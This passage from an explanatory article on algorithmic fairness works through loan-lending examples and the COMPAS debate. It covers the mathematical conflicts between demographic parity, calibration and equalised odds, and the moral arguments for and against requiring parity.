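| Repaid, out of those accepted | 69.6% | 63.8% |
| Average score of those who would repay | 62.4 | 51.3 |
| Average score of those who would default | 56.4 | 48.7 |

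Although the score is exactly calibrated and the lender applies the same threshold to everyone, a member of group A who will default is almost three times as likely to get a loan as a member of group B who would repay.

This can happen because the score does not predict repayment very well. Within each group, people who repay score only slightly higher than people who default, so most of the difference between the groups remains among those who repay. The score of a person from group B who would have repaid is correct on average for people like them, but the lender cannot tell them apart from those who would default.

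In the fifth row, accepted applicants in group B repay less often than those in group A because their scores are bunched just above the threshold. The decision therefore violates sufficiency, even though the score it is based on satisfies it. Chouldechova notes that this can happen with a well-calibrated score, since the result depends on how each group's scores are distributed. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) studies how to make decisions that satisfy sufficiency from calibrated scores, and works out which decisions are feasible for each group separately.

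### Parity and calibration conflict whenever average outcomes differ

A score can satisfy both demographic parity and calibration within groups only if all groups have the same average outcome.

1. A group's average outcome can be found by taking the average outcome at each score and then averaging over the group's scores: E[Y | A = a] = E[ E[Y | R, A = a] | A = a ].
2. By calibration, the average outcome at each score is the score itself, so E[Y | A = a] = E[R | A = a].
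3. By parity, the average score is the same in every group, so E[R | A = a] = E[R].

Every group's average outcome therefore equals E[R]. The argument uses only averages, so even mean parity conflicts with calibration. The proof doesn't require a yes/no outcome, so the result covers predicted exam marks as well as loans. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) makes the same observation for yes/no outcomes in a remark on statistical parity.

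In the loan example, 57% of all applicants would repay. If the lender adjusts the scores so that both groups average 57, the scores will be miscalibrated for both, because group A's members will repay on average 3 percentage points more often than their scores indicate, and group B's members 7 points less often.

Full parity also conflicts with sufficiency, so relabelling the scores doesn't help. Sufficiency means that the distribution of outcomes at each score is the same in every group, and full parity means that every group has the same distribution of scores. If both hold, every group must have the same overall distribution of outcomes, so they can't both hold when the groups' outcomes differ in average, or even just in spread.

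Calibration is also hard to restore after parity has been imposed. Benger and Ligett prove in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* that if a score carries less information about the group than the outcome does, no further processing of that score alone can produce sufficiency. A score that satisfies parity carries no information about the group, so someone who receives only parity-adjusted scores, without group labels, cannot recover calibrated ones if outcomes differ between groups. The theorem also applies to features, so a lender who removes everything that reveals the group may make sufficiency unattainable for any model trained on what remains.

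The conflict between calibration and demographic parity arises when both are required of the same output. A lender can keep a calibrated score and apply a different threshold to each group. With thresholds of about 63.6 for group A and 52.4 for group B, it would accept 38.2% of each group and make the same total number of loans as before. The decisions would then satisfy parity, although the score still would not.

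### Parity and equalised odds conflict when the outcome is yes or no

Suppose that a score satisfies equalised odds. Let T be the share of people with a positive outcome who score at least t, and F the share of people with a negative outcome who do. By equalised odds, T and F are the same in every group. Write p_a and p_b for the two groups' base rates. Each group's selection rate is then a weighted average of T and F:

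P(R ≥ t | A = a) = p_a T + (1 − p_a) F  and  P(R ≥ t | A = b) = p_b T + (1 − p_b) F.

Subtracting gives

selection-rate gap = (p_a − p_b)(T − F).

Parity requires this product to be zero at every threshold, so either the base rates are equal or T equals F at every threshold. In the second case, people with positive and negative outcomes have the same distribution of scores, so the score is useless for predicting the outcome.

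Even a perfect predictor can violate demographic parity. If the lender knew exactly who would repay and lent only to them, T would be 1 and F would be 0 in both groups. Equalised odds and calibration would both hold, but the lender would accept 60% of group A and 50% of group B. To achieve parity, it would have to turn down people it knows will repay, lend to people it knows will default, or both.

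The formula also shows that the conflict can be mild. Since T − F cannot exceed 1, the selection-rate gap under equalised odds is never larger than the difference in base rates. In the loan example, that caps the gap at 10 percentage points, compared with 39.4 under the lender's current rule. If the lender accepted 58% of repayers and 38% of defaulters in both groups, it would accept 50% of group A and 48% of group B. The gap would then be 2 points, so equalised odds would remove nearly all of the current disparity. The gap under equalised odds is large only when base rates are very different and the predictions are good. With base rates of 70% and 30%, and a model that accepts 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters, it would be 32 points.

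When equalised odds fails, the gap has an additional part. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive an identity that splits the difference between two groups' scores into differences among people with the same outcome and a term for the difference in base rates. For selection rates it reads

selection-rate gap = p_a (T_a − T_b) + (1 − p_a)(F_a − F_b) + (p_a − p_b)(T_b − F_b),

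where T_a and T_b are now the true positive rates in each group and F_a and F_b the false positive rates. In the loan example, the last term contributes 0.6 of the 39.4 points. Swapping the roles of the two groups raises its share to 2.0 points. Either way, at least 37 points of the gap are between people who would have behaved the same way with a loan. A lender who defends the unequal acceptance rates by pointing to unequal repayment rates has explained only a small part of them.

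*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) rewrites statistical parity in terms of false positive and false negative rates, and shows the relationship visually to help people choose a trade-off.

### With three possible outcomes, parity and equalised odds can both hold

The argument above depends on the outcome having only two values. Suppose instead that borrowers can repay nothing, part or all of a loan, coded as 0, 1 and 2. A model predicts high or low for each applicant, and the chance of a high prediction depends only on the outcome.

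| Outcome | Share of group one | Share of group two | Chance of a high prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (repays nothing) | 45% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 (repays part) | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 2 (repays all) | 35% | 30% | 90% |

Equalised odds holds, because people with the same outcome have the same chance of a high prediction in both groups. The overall rates of high predictions are

group one: 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.40,

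group two: 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.60 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.40.

Parity therefore holds as well. The groups' average outcomes differ, at 0.9 and 1.2, and the prediction is informative, since people who repay in full are nine times as likely to get a high prediction as people who repay nothing.

Demographic parity and equalised odds can hold together here because the differences between the groups' outcome shares can cancel. Group one has a larger share of people at both extremes, and group two has a larger share in the middle. With only two outcomes, one group's surplus of repayers equals the other's surplus of defaulters, so the differences would cancel only if repayers and defaulters had the same chance of a high prediction.

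Calibration still fails, as it must when the groups' average outcomes differ. People with a low prediction have an average outcome of 0.38 in group one and 0.90 in group two. For people with a high prediction, the averages are nearly equal, at 1.68 and 1.65.

The example relies on carefully chosen numbers. If group two's shares were 10%, 50% and 40%, its rate of high predictions would be 47%, and parity would fail. A more natural case comes from regression. Suppose that outcomes in two groups are normally distributed around 50, with standard deviations of 5 and 15, and that a model predicts only whether each person's outcome is above 50. If the model is right 80% of the time, whatever the person's group or outcome, half of each group gets a prediction of "above 50". Parity and equalised odds both hold, although outcomes vary much more in the second group.

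### The separate conflict between calibration and equalised odds

The best-known impossibility result in the field doesn't involve demographic parity. It arose from a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Critics of the report, including Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that defendants with the same rating reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. (The positive outcome here is reoffending, so a false positive harms the person, unlike in the loan example.)

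Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the tension between these findings was unavoidable. They considered calibration within groups together with two balance conditions. The first requires people with a positive outcome to have the same average score in both groups, and the second requires the same for people with a negative outcome. Equalised odds implies both balance conditions.

Let x be the average score of people with a negative outcome and y that of people with a positive outcome. By balance, x and y are the same in both groups. By calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate p, so

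(1 − p) x + p y = p,  or equivalently  (1 − p) x = p (1 − y).

With the base rates from the loan example, this gives 0.4x = 0.6(1 − y) for group A and 0.5x = 0.5(1 − y) for group B. The second equation simplifies to x = 1 − y. Substituting this into the first gives 0.4x = 0.6x, so x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. The same result holds for any two unequal base rates.

Chouldechova reached a similar conclusion for yes/no ratings. Among people rated high risk, a share PPV, the positive predictive value, go on to reoffend. The ratio of false positives to true positives is therefore (1 − PPV) / PPV. Writing each count as a share of the group gives

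FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR),

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, at least one of the error rates must differ.

Her data covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Of the 3,696 Black defendants, 51% reoffended, compared with 39% of the 2,454 white defendants. If a rating had a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups, the formula would give false positive rates of about 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. In the actual data, COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and PPV was also about equal between the groups at cutoffs of 4 or more on its ten-point scale. Both error rates differed between the groups across the range of cutoffs, so raising the cutoff would not have answered ProPublica's objection.

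Neither of these works treated demographic parity as a serious option for criminal justice. Chouldechova considers parity better suited to hiring and admissions. The argument is about which criterion is morally appropriate, and the mathematics does not settle that.

The conflict between equalised odds and sufficiency, like that between parity and equalised odds, can disappear when outcomes have more than two values. In an example adapted from Benger and Ligett, a loan has three instalments, and each borrower pays each instalment independently, with a chance of 1/2 in one group and 1/4 in the other. The outcome records exactly which instalments a borrower paid. A predictor that correctly gives the number paid, but not which ones, satisfies equalised odds because it depends only on the outcome. It also satisfies sufficiency because, for example, among people who paid two instalments, all three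 possible patterns are equally likely in both groups. Both criteria hold even though the predictor is imperfect and the groups' outcomes differ. Parity fails because the average number of payments is 1.5 in one group and 0.75 in the other.

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives another counterexample for numerical predictions and identifies conditions under which the impossibility still holds. So of the three pairwise conflicts, only the one between parity and calibration holds for every kind of outcome.

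### How closely the criteria can be met together

Criteria that cannot all be satisfied exactly may still be satisfied approximately. The identity from Matsui Smola and Smola gives a bound for parity and equalised odds. If the selection rates and both error rates each differ between groups by at most a tolerance ε, then (p_a − p_b)(T_b − F_b) is at most 2ε. In the loan example, a tolerance of 1 percentage point allows the lender to accept repayers in group B at a rate up to 20 points higher than defaulters. Its current rule achieves a difference of 20 points in group A and 6 in group B, so this tolerance would not constrain it much. A much better model, with a difference of 60 points, would need a tolerance of at least 3 points.

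Better prediction thus makes parity and equalised odds harder to combine. It has the opposite effect on calibration and equalised odds. Elzayn and Goldin consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. For a yes/no outcome they prove that

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (share of group A among positive outcomes − share of group A among negative outcomes).

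Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome, and miscalibration is the difference between their average outcomes among people with the same score. Each is a weighted sum of these differences, with more weight on outcomes or scores that are common and that both groups share. In the loan example, with scores written as probabilities, the mean squared error is 0.231. Group A makes up 73.7% of those who would repay and 65.1% of those who would default, so the right-hand side is 0.0198. Miscalibration is zero, so imbalance makes up all of this amount, about 62% of which comes from people who would repay.

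A more accurate score has a smaller total violation to divide between the two. In experiments on benchmark data, Elzayn and Goldin found that many methods meant to improve fairness mostly exchanged one violation for another, and that methods that reduced accuracy tended to increase the total. They also cite 2023 experiments by Bell and colleagues, in which allowing small violations made it feasible to satisfy several criteria together, more so for better models. Violations in opposite directions cancel in the identity, so a small total does not guarantee that each violation is small.

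Demographic parity is not part of this total, which is zero for a perfect predictor even if the groups' selection rates differ. However, the derivation first splits the association between outcome and group according to the score, and this step also applies to mean parity. It implies that the difference in average outcomes equals the difference in average scores plus the ratio of miscalibration to the product of the two groups' population shares. In the loan example, equalising the average scores would therefore raise miscalibration from 0 to 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.021. The right-hand side of the identity reaches 0.021 only if the score is the same for everyone. It is smaller for any informative score, so imbalance must be negative. On balance, members of group A would then score lower than members of group B with the same outcome, and this reversed difference would grow with the score's accuracy.

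A second identity includes all three criteria. It uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is zero only if the two are independent, so it can measure departures from each criterion. Benger and Ligett use the fact that

I(R; A) + I(Y; A | R) = I(Y; A) + I(R; A | Y).

The terms on the left are the departures from parity and from sufficiency. On the right, I(Y; A) is a property of the population that no predictor can change, and the last term is the departure from equalised odds. Both sides equal the total information that the score and outcome together carry about the group. For the lender's decisions at a threshold of 60, the terms in bits are

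0.1132 + 0.0005 = 0.0061 + 0.1076.

Setting one departure to zero shows how the other two are linked:

- Under exact parity, the departure from sufficiency is 0.0061 plus the departure from equalised odds.
- Under exact equalised odds, the departures from parity and sufficiency add up to 0.0061.
- Under exact sufficiency, the departure from parity is 0.0061 plus the departure from equalised odds, so reducing one reduces the other by the same amount.

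At least by this measure, people who insist on calibrated scores therefore don't have to choose between moving towards parity and moving towards equalised odds. However, the small numbers can mislead, because mutual information grows roughly with the square of a disparity. A value of 0.0061 bits corresponds to base rates of 60% and 50%, a difference most lenders would care about.

Benger and Ligett also study which combinations of departures are achievable. If the features contain all the information that group membership carries about the outcome, the smallest possible departure from sufficiency falls along a convex curve as the permitted departure from equalised odds rises. They suggest that a small relaxation of calibration could therefore bring a relatively large improvement in equalised odds. Convexity does not guarantee this, because a straight line is also convex and the curve's actual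 shape depends on the data.

Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, uses the same measure of departure from equalised odds, I(R; A | Y), and compares it with the information the prediction carries about the outcome, I(R; Y). If a decision-maker may choose at random between predictors and record which one was used, the best achievable trade-off is a concave curve. Each further equal reduction in the departure from equalised odds then loses at least as much predictive information as the one before. Mixing two predictors is enough to get arbitrarily close to any point on the curve.

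On the bank marketing data, Xu found that enforcing equalised odds exactly or almost exactly lost much of the predictive information, while allowing a very small violation recovered almost all of it. This is encouraging for anyone willing to accept approximate equalised odds, but it comes from one dataset and does not address demographic parity.

Xu also identifies a case in which the trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose the features are independent of the group among people with the same outcome, and every outcome occurs in every group. A predictor that satisfies equalised odds exactly can then perform no better than the best predictor that doesn't use the group.

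Chance pushes sample estimates of these departures upward, as it does with gaps in selection rates. Xu's formula puts the excess at about 1/n in natural units for a yes/no prediction, a yes/no outcome and two groups, where n is the number of people. For 20 possible occupations and nine groups, the excess is about 1,520/n, so a reliable estimate requires a very large sample.

Final decisions can also come closer to satisfying equalised odds than the probabilities behind them. On a dataset of celebrity photographs and on census data about occupations, Xu found that several methods seemed competitive only after their probabilities were converted into definite predictions. Among people with the same outcome, the probabilities still depended on the group. An auditor who checks equalised odds only for final decisions would miss this, and the violation could reappear if someone later used the probabilities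 directly.

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups differ in their features, then for any finite checklist of group comparisons that all come out equal, some other comparison will come out unequal, even when base rates are the same. But the theorem guarantees only that some function of the features has different averages in the two groups, and that function may have no bearing on how anyone is treated. The result is therefore a good reason not to treat passing a checklist as proof of fairness, but a weaker reason to think that a given model is unfair.

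## Arguments for making independence the target, and objections

The four main arguments for requiring demographic parity are that recorded outcomes are distorted, that differences between groups are real but unjust, that auditors can check parity without trustworthy outcomes, and that an independent score reveals nothing about a person's group.

### Distorted records and equal groups

Decision-makers rarely observe what they care about. A college may want intelligent and persistent students, but it sees only test results and application forms. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, point out that any claim about the fairness of a decision rests on an assumption about how the measurements relate to the true qualities. One such assumption is "what you see is what you get", meaning that the measurements are roughly accurate for everyone.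 Another is "we're all equal", meaning that the true qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group, even if the measurements differ. As a reason to distrust measurements, they cite research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, an American college admissions test, work differently for African American students.

The argument for parity is then:

1. The records understate the true qualities of one group.
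2. The true qualities have the same distribution in every group.
3. Decisions should follow the true qualities.
4. Decisions should therefore have the same distribution in every group.

The conclusion follows from steps 2 and 3. Step 1 explains why an accurate model of the records would violate parity.

Many ways of assigning scores give both groups the same distribution, but matching people by rank can determine who gets which score. Suppose the numbers in the loan example are managers' ratings of employees, and that true performance has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 12 in both groups. Managers rate group A accurately, but they give a member of group B whose true performance is t a rating of 10 + 2t/3. Group B's ratings then have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 8, as in the loan example. An employee in group B whose true performance is 72 gets a rating of 58, which is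 at the 84th percentile of the group. The 84th percentile of group A is 72, so matching by rank gives the employee a score equal to their true performance.

This works for everyone in group B, and for any distortion that preserves the order within the group. If g is an increasing function and g(t) is the rating of someone whose true performance is t, then

F_B(g(t)) = F_A(t),  so  Q_A(F_B(g(t))) = t.

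The distortion leaves each person's rank unchanged, and when the true distributions are equal, the rank determines the true score.

Real discrimination may not preserve the order of people within a group. Suppose half of group B's managers are prejudiced and take 20 points off every rating, while the others are fair. Two employees in group B who both deserve 60 could then get ratings of 40 and 60. Replacing each rating with the one at the same rank in group A changes these to about 53 and 67. The two groups now have the same distribution of ratings, but the employee with the prejudiced manager is still rated too low, and the other is now rated too high.

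Step 2 is the most contested. If the original ratings were accurate, rank matching would overrate group B by an average of 10 points. Friedler and colleagues accept that if the groups really differ, parity discriminates against the better-performing group, whose members get worse decisions than less skilled people in the other group. They also note that biased measurement can exaggerate a real difference, so evidence of bias is not evidence that the groups are equal.

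A defender of parity can reply that the assumption does not have to be exactly right. If group B's true average were 56, the ratings would understate it by 6 points and rank matching would overstate it by 4. Parity gives a more accurate average than the records whenever distortion accounts for more than half of the gap. But the decision-maker still needs independent evidence about the size of the distortion.

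### Real differences with unjust causes

Friedler and colleagues mention another reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups may differ but a decision-maker should treat them as equal because the differences come from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. They treat the two readings as one assumption because the mathematics is the same, while Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) separate them in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* because the moral arguments are different.

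In an example from the philosopher and computer scientist Reuben Binns, women have been less likely than men to repay loans. Perhaps lenders gave men more time to pay, so equally reliable women ended up with worse records. Or perhaps women were more often single parents, which made repayment harder. In the second case the records are accurate, but a woman is no more responsible for unfair social arrangements than for a lender's leniency towards men. If people should not be disadvantaged by things they are not responsible for, both explanations seem to support parity.

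Hertweck and colleagues turn this into a general rule and then argue against it. Under this rule, setting measurement error aside, decisions should be independent of group if and only if the groups are born with equal potential and injustice has made their abilities unequal.

One difficulty is deciding which differences are unjust. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust when people are not responsible for them. John Rawls's theory permits some inequalities that come from natural talent, if social class at birth has no influence and the arrangements benefit the worst off. Some philosophers think it is never unjust for parents to give their children an advantage by reading them bedtime stories, even if the habit is more common in some cultures. Whether to require parity can therefore depend on values as well as facts. Hertweck and colleagues reply that the theories often agree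 in practice, and that American society today is arguably very unjust by the standards of both Rawls and the luck egalitarians.

A deeper objection is that injustice may not call for parity even when everyone agrees that it exists. In one example, children in two groups would be equally at risk of a severe congenital disorder if discrimination had not forced many mothers in one group to live near polluting factories. As a result, children in that group get the disorder more often. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but gives the child monthly migraines, and a perfect test shows which children need it. More children in the disadvantaged group receive the treatment, so parity fails. Yet nobody has a reason to want a different decision, because changing one to move towards parity would either leave a child with the disorder or give a healthy child migraines.

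One might object that the treatment helps only those who need it, whereas everyone wants a job or a loan. Hertweck and colleagues answer that many of the usual examples also help some recipients and harm others: a university place can harm a student who cannot keep up, and parole can harm someone who reoffends and returns to prison with a worse record. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. The argument from injustice is more persuasive for a good that benefits nearly everyone who gets it than for one whose value depends on the outcome being predicted.

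Parity can also seem right when no injustice caused the difference between groups. In Hertweck and colleagues' second example, rescue drones search for survivors of a flood. A drone saves more people in the crowded city than in the suburbs, so a system that maximises lives saved gives one group, which lives mostly in the city, perhaps ten times the other group's chance of rescue. The groups live apart only because of a mild, innocent preference for neighbours like themselves. Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone equally deserves rescue, so chances should not depend on group, although they would accept a compromise between equal chances and more lives saved. They concede that this example is less decisive than the medical one. Together the examples suggest considering who benefits from a decision and who has a claim to that benefit, as well as what caused the difference between groups.

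### Checking parity when outcomes are missing or unreliable

Outcomes are missing for the applicants a lender rejects, and arrest records or managers' ratings may reflect prejudice. Any criterion that uses such outcomes is affected by these problems. Parity does not use them, so *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) considers it suitable when flawed or biased measurement makes the outcome untrustworthy. Hardt, Price and Srebro, who proposed equalised odds as an alternative to parity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), also warn that the measured outcome may be unreliable or biased.

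However, being easy to check does not make a condition the right one. A check that ignores outcomes cannot distinguish careful from careless selection, and *Machine learning fairness notions* describes parity as particularly easy to game. Ease of checking is a better reason to measure parity than to enforce it. An auditor without reliable outcome data can still find a large gap in selection rates and ask the decision-maker to explain it.

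### A score that reveals nothing about group membership

Someone who sees only an independent score learns nothing about the person's group, and no later calculation from the score alone can recover that information. Dwork and colleagues count this as an advantage, because parity neutralises features that together reveal the group. Independence may also help with stereotypes, since even a fair algorithm can reinforce harmful ones by drawing attention to statistical differences between groups, as Hedden (2021) notes in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*.

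Independence gives weaker protection against revealing group membership when people see more than the score. Suppose half of each group gets a high score, and half of each group answers yes to a question on the application form. In group A, everyone with a high score answers yes and everyone with a low score answers no, while in group B the answers are reversed. Neither the score nor the answer alone reveals anything about a person's group, but together they identify it for everyone.

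What people do after a decision can also reveal their group. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, an advertiser shows an advertisement to equal shares of two groups, but selects people who are likely to want the product in one group and people who are very unlikely to want it in the other. If 100 people in each group see the advertisement, and 20 in the first group and 1 in the second click on it, then someone who clicks has about a 95% chance of being in the first group.

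### Breast cancer risk and discriminatory pay

About 1% of breast cancers occur in men. If a health service can screen a fifth of all adults, selecting them by an accurate risk score would give nearly all the places to women, whereas parity between the sexes would give about half to men. The argument from distorted records doesn't apply here, because the difference in risk is real and doctors have reliable diagnoses to check the score against. The argument from injustice doesn't apply either, because the cause is mainly biological. Concealing the patient's sex would only make the score less accurate. Lifetime risk is roughly 12% for women and 0.1% for men, so scores with equal averages would put both at about 6%, which is half the true figure for women and sixty times the true figure for men.

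The case for parity is much stronger when a model predicts salaries from discriminatory pay. Suppose a company has paid women 10% less than men for the same work, so that men average $50,000 and women $45,000. A model that accurately predicts past salaries will repeat the discrimination if the company uses it to set new offers. If the men and women are equally productive and every woman was underpaid by the same percentage, giving each woman the salary at the same percentile among men corrects the underpayment exactly.

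Parity alone does not require this solution. With equal numbers of men and women, the company could also satisfy parity by averaging the two salaries at each rank, which would bring both averages to $47,500 and leave everyone below the correct pay. The purpose of the prediction also matters. A lawyer calculating how much the company owes its female employees needs an accurate estimate of what it paid them, and a model that satisfied parity would hide the underpayment. If men and women at the company do different jobs, only part of the gap may come from discrimination, which is a reason to consider the partial forms of parity.

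### Choosing the wrong members of a group

Dwork and colleagues describe employers who satisfy parity by selecting unqualified members of a group, so that those people's failure seems to justify later discrimination. They call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A milder form can occur when a firm under audit interviews enough minority candidates but takes little care to invite the best ones.

In the loan example, the lender can satisfy parity by accepting 38.2% of each group. If it chooses the applicants with the highest scores in each group, about 72% of the borrowers in group A and 58% of those in group B repay. If it instead chooses the lowest scores in group B, only 42% of that group's borrowers repay, but the selection rates are still equal. Even when the lender chooses the highest scores in both groups, repayment rates differ by 14 percentage points, which someone hostile to group B could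 use against that group.

An employer can also choose the wrong candidates unintentionally. Dwork and colleagues imagine two cultures, one that steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and one that steers them towards finance. If an employer ignores group membership and looks for economics students in both, it will miss the best candidates from the first, even if it hires equally from each.

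*Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) replies that a decision-maker should choose the most useful predictor among those that satisfy parity, which rules out random, careless or malicious selection. This is good advice for a designer acting in good faith, but an auditor cannot tell from selection rates alone whether the designer followed it. Identifying the best members of a group also requires trustworthy outcomes, at least for comparisons within the group, so anyone who uses this reply gives up much of parity's advantage of not needing such outcomes.

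*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* raises a related objection. Liberal political philosophy calls for treating individuals equally regardless of their protected characteristics. Machine learning researchers have translated this into equal outcomes, which they measure as parity, but parity can hold even when individuals are treated unequally. For example, a lender could score one group by income and another by postcode, then adjust the scores until their distributions matched. The scores would satisfy parity even though the lender had judged the two groups by different rules.

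### Whether counterfactual fairness amounts to parity

Counterfactual fairness is stricter than demographic parity because it also restricts which members of a group receive which scores. It requires a person's prediction to have the same distribution as it would if they had belonged to another group. Making this comparison requires a model of cause and effect, because changing a person's group would also change whatever group membership influences, such as a student's coursework.

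Rosenblatt and Witter argued in 2023 that counterfactual fairness is basically the same as demographic parity. They claimed that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies parity, and that any predictor that satisfies parity becomes counterfactually fair after a simple modification. Silva replied in 2024 that the equivalence does not hold.

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, clarify the relationship. In their model, each student has an underlying ability V that is independent of the group, and ability and group both influence coursework. They assume that V can be worked out from the features and the group. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to parity among people with the same ability:

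P(R ≤ r | V = v, A = a) = P(R ≤ r | V = v)  for every score r, ability v and group a.

Ordinary parity follows from this. Ability has the same distribution in every group, so averaging both sides over ability gives every group the same overall distribution of scores.

Demographic parity alone does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. Suppose half of each group has high ability, and a college admits the high-ability applicants from group A and the low-ability applicants from group B. It admits 50% of both groups, so parity holds, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision if they had belonged to the other group. The employer in Dwork and colleagues' example raises the same problem.

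The step from counterfactual fairness to parity requires ability to be independent of group. Suppose weaker students in group A tend not to apply, so 60% of its applicants have high ability, compared with 50% in group B. A college that admits exactly the high-ability applicants treats people of equal ability alike, but it admits 60% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B.

Counterfactual fairness avoids an important weakness of parity, but an auditor needs a causal model and an estimate of something nobody observes, as well as scores and group labels, to check it. The assumption that makes counterfactual fairness imply parity is also close to the contested claim that groups have equal potential.

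### The cost in profit

Hardt and colleagues make two objections to parity. First, it allows a decision-maker to choose the wrong members of a group, which can happen without malice when there is little data about that group. Second, it can make decisions much less useful. When base rates differ, parity rules out even a perfect predictor, which they say can hardly be discriminatory because it represents the actual outcome.

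One estimate of the lost profit used 301,536 scores from the Federal Reserve's 2003 credit data, covering four racial groups, and a hypothetical lender who profits from people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. The lender earned the most with a separate threshold for each group. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of that maximum, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and parity 69.8%. With a single threshold, Black applicants who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than such applicants in other groups, while under parity they found it easier.

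The 69.8% figure is not a good estimate of what parity would cost a real lender. Hardt and colleagues used the data's broad measure of default partly because it makes differences between the criteria easier to see. At the usual cut-off for the best loan rates, the chance of default by this measure was 18%, compared with about 2% for an individual new loan. The cost also varies between populations. In the loan example, if the lender breaks even at a 60% chance of repayment, accepting 38.2% of each group keeps about 86% of the maximum profit.

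Defenders of parity can also question the claim about perfect prediction. A model that perfectly predicts prejudiced ratings reproduces the prejudice, so an employer may lose nothing of value by departing from those ratings. This reply is weaker for lending, because a default costs the lender money whatever caused it. If injustice caused the defaults, someone still has to decide whether the lender, other borrowers or the public should pay to correct it.

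### Loans that leave borrowers worse off

Parity can also harm the people it is supposed to help. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study a lender whose decisions change its borrowers' credit scores. Repaying a loan raises the score and defaulting lowers it, while rejection has no effect. The average change in a group is therefore

average change = share accepted × average change among those accepted.

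"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" assumes that a lender needs a higher chance of repayment to profit on average than a borrower needs to improve their credit score on average, so any loan that is profitable on average also improves the borrower's score on average. This is plausible because a bank can lose the whole loan but gains only the interest. Under this assumption, a lender that simply maximises profit never lowers a group's average credit score. Parity can improve on this result by giving more loans to people who would benefit, or worsen it by also lending to people who are too likely to default.

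The loan example shows both possibilities. Suppose the lender breaks even at a repayment chance of 60%, and each repaid loan adds 1 point to the borrower's credit. A default takes away either 1 point or 1.5 points. The last two columns give the total change for every 100 members of group B.

| Rule | Share of group B accepted | Borrowers who repay | Change if a default costs 1 point | Change if a default costs 1.5 points |
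|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold of 60 for everyone | 10.6% | 63.8% | +2.9 | +1.0 |
| Parity, with the same number of loans in total | 38.2% | 58.0% | +6.1 | −1.9 |
| Parity, at group A's original rate | 50.0% | 56.4% | +6.4 | −4.5 |

If a default lowers a borrower's credit by 1 point, a loan helps anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and parity more than doubles the group's gain. If a default lowers it by 1.5 points, a borrower needs a 60% chance of repaying to benefit on average. Parity then extends loans to many people who are likely to end up worse off, and the group's average credit falls.

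The bottom row matters when group B is small. A profit-maximising lender subject to parity must compromise between the rates it would prefer for the two groups. If nearly all its customers belong to group A, it will keep that group's rate near 50% and raise group B's rate to match. Liu and colleagues prove that parity can therefore be most harmful to a small minority.

Equal opportunity can avoid harm that parity causes, but it can also lead the lender to accept fewer people from a disadvantaged group than it would without any constraint. Parity never does this when the lender would otherwise accept the disadvantaged group at a lower rate. Parity is also more likely to help if the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, because the lender starts out making too few loans to that group. This supports the argument from distorted records.

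As a more direct alternative, Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the loans that most improve the group's credit, subject to a limit on lost profit. This requires knowing how loans affect borrowers. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) notes that their analysis assumes an exact formula for the effect, and proposes a method that does not need one.

The model covers only one round of decisions, so it leaves out benefits that take longer to appear. Liu and colleagues cite Hu and Chen's model of a labour market, in which imposing parity on temporary jobs leads to an equitable long-term result in permanent ones. Together, the two models give no general reason to expect parity to help or to harm, because the outcome depends on the size and duration of each decision's effects.

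### Equality by making some people worse off

The lender in the loan example could satisfy parity by accepting 10.6% of both groups. Group A would get 74 loans instead of 350, and group B would still get 32. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, which means making a better-off group worse off only to reduce the gap, when this isn't necessary to help anyone else.

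Critics object that levelling down does needless harm, particularly in medicine, where worse performance can mean missed cancers. They say it also shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, and can stigmatise groups and weaken solidarity between them. They add that it wastes an opportunity to improve the position of disadvantaged people, as equality law and fairness research are meant to do. Many theories of justice also reject it, including those that prioritise the worst off and those that aim for everyone to have enough.

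Not every loss to the better-off group counts as levelling down. If the lender can make only 382 loans, parity reduces group A's loans from 350 to 267 and raises group B's from 32 to 115. Group A's loss makes group B's gain possible, so the levelling-down objection does not apply. It has little force against parity in hiring or admissions when the number of places is fixed, although the better-off group may have other complaints.

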